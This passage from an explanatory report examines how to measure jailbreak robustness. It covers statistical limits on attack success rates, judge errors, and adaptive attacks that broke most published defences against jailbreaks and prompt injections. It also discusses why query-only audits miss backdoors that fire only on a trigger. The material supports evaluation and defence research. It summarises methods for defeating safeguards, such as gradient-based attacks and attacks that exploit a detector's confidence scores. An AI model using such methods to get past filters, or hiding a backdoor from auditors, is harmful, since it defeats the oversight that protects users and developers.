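The limit is also too low if the judge misses real successes. With a judge that misses 16.4% of them, like the one in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the limit after 1,000 apparent failures rises from 0.3% to about 0.36%.

A larger problem is that attempts are rarely independent. Ten attempts at each of 100 goals make 1,000 attempts, but if the model nearly always treats the same goal the same way, they are closer to 100 independent trials. If every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is then about 3%. PAIR's failure on all 100 goals against Claude 2.1 is likewise compatible with success on up to 3% of similar goals.

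Above all, the rule covers only attempts drawn in the same way as those in the test. A thousand failures with random capitalization put no upper limit on the success rate of persuasion or of methods not yet invented. The same is true of failures with published jailbreaks, since developers may have trained the model to refuse exactly those.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks can be weak evidence of robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The success rates originally reported for most of these were near zero, but with attacks adapted to each defence, they raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Two defences that work by changing the prompt had rates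 as low as 1% against fixed attacks and above 95% against adaptive ones. The lowest adaptive rate mentioned for any of the four detection filters was 71%.

The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not just fooled the judge. But the attack success rates don't predict how often an ordinary customer would succeed. Some attacks used gradients or a detector's confidence scores, and the attackers had plenty of computing power because the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took.

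Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. Hundreds of people try more ideas than one program, so we can't infer much about how a typical individual would do. But the result does show that a system can withstand a good automated attack and still have weaknesses that people can find.

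Extensive human testing can also miss attacks that automated search finds. Zhu and colleagues report that automated query-only search defeated classifiers that Anthropic had previously hardened through such testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one version that underwent more than 1,700 hours of it.

Nasr and colleagues think that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A failed attack is still useful evidence if skilled people knew the defence, had time to adapt to it and tried seriously to break it. It is much weaker evidence if the testers only ran an old list of prompts.

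Testing models of every size on the same prompts shows how well each model resists those prompts, but not how well it would resist an attacker who adapts.

### What queries cannot reveal

Testing a model through its replies has limits that better attacks do not remove. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, there are too many possible prompts to cover, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and their results reflect those guesses. Rare failures are especially easy to miss. For example, a model with a backdoor misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so every test will look normal unless a tester happens to include that trigger.

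A tester who can only send queries cannot examine the parts of a system separately, and so often cannot tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because a filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test prompts can also change the replies to them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access allows stronger attacks, and further training can show whether a model still has harmful abilities. The paper argues that resistance to these stronger attacks gives more assurance than resistance to queries alone.

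Query-only tests are still useful because they match what most outsiders can do. An attack that requires a closed model's weights may reveal a real flaw that customers cannot exploit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access, because it yields concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. The tests also do not depend on a model's internals, so researchers can use the same test on models of any size or design.

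The argument that query-only tests show what outsiders can do is weaker for open-weight models, whose users can compute gradients, remove filters and retrain the model. Even with closed models, outsiders can try far more than a test usually includes. A research team may spend a few weeks and a fixed budget, while a popular product has millions of users who can share what they find. A query-only test is therefore good evidence of what people with similar skills and resources could do to the product at that time, but poor evidence that the product has no serious weakness.

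### What a sound size comparison needs

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need models that differ only in size, with the same pretraining data and safety training. They would need several training runs per size, to compare the differences between sizes with the differences between runs. They would also need more than two sizes, because attack success may peak somewhere in between. Chang and colleagues repeated part of their study at 150 and 300 million parameters, so this design is feasible for very small models, but several full training runs at 70 billion parameters would be extremely expensive. Comparing many model families, each with several sizes, would be cheaper, though differences in safety training would still add uncertainty.

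All the models should run on the same kind of service, with the same numerical precision and sampling settings. If that is impossible, the researchers should run at least one model under both setups and measure the difference.

The attack should adapt to the target's replies, and researchers should spend equal effort adjusting it to each model size. They should allow every model the same number of queries per goal and report how success grows with the number of queries, since the ranking of two models can change as that number rises. A baseline that repeats the unaltered request the same number of times would show how much the attack adds. Using at least two attacker models would also help, one that stays the same for every target and one that becomes more capable as the targets do.

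People should label a sample of replies from every model without knowing its size. Refusals, incoherent replies and useful harmful answers need separate counts, so that readers can see whether a low success rate comes from caution or incompetence. The labels also provide t and f for each size, and the researchers can then correct the measured rate with

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

This gives 50% for both of the models with measured rates of 46% and 60%. But the sample of reread replies has to be large enough to estimate f accurately. Pal's checker reread about 80 replies per model. Even if all 80 had been failures and the judge had wrongly counted none of them as successes, f could still be as high as 3.7%, which is twice the 72B model's success rate on plain requests. The final count should also come from a judge that the attack did not use during its search.

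The list of goals should be longer than most studies use. For two models with success rates near 20%, the number of goals needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

n = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in success rate between models requires about 1,000 goals. With 100 goals, the difference would have to be about 16 points to be detectable. A paired analysis could require fewer goals because every model faces the same ones. More goals would not make up for having only one training run per size, so researchers with a limited budget may learn more from testing additional models than from adding goals.
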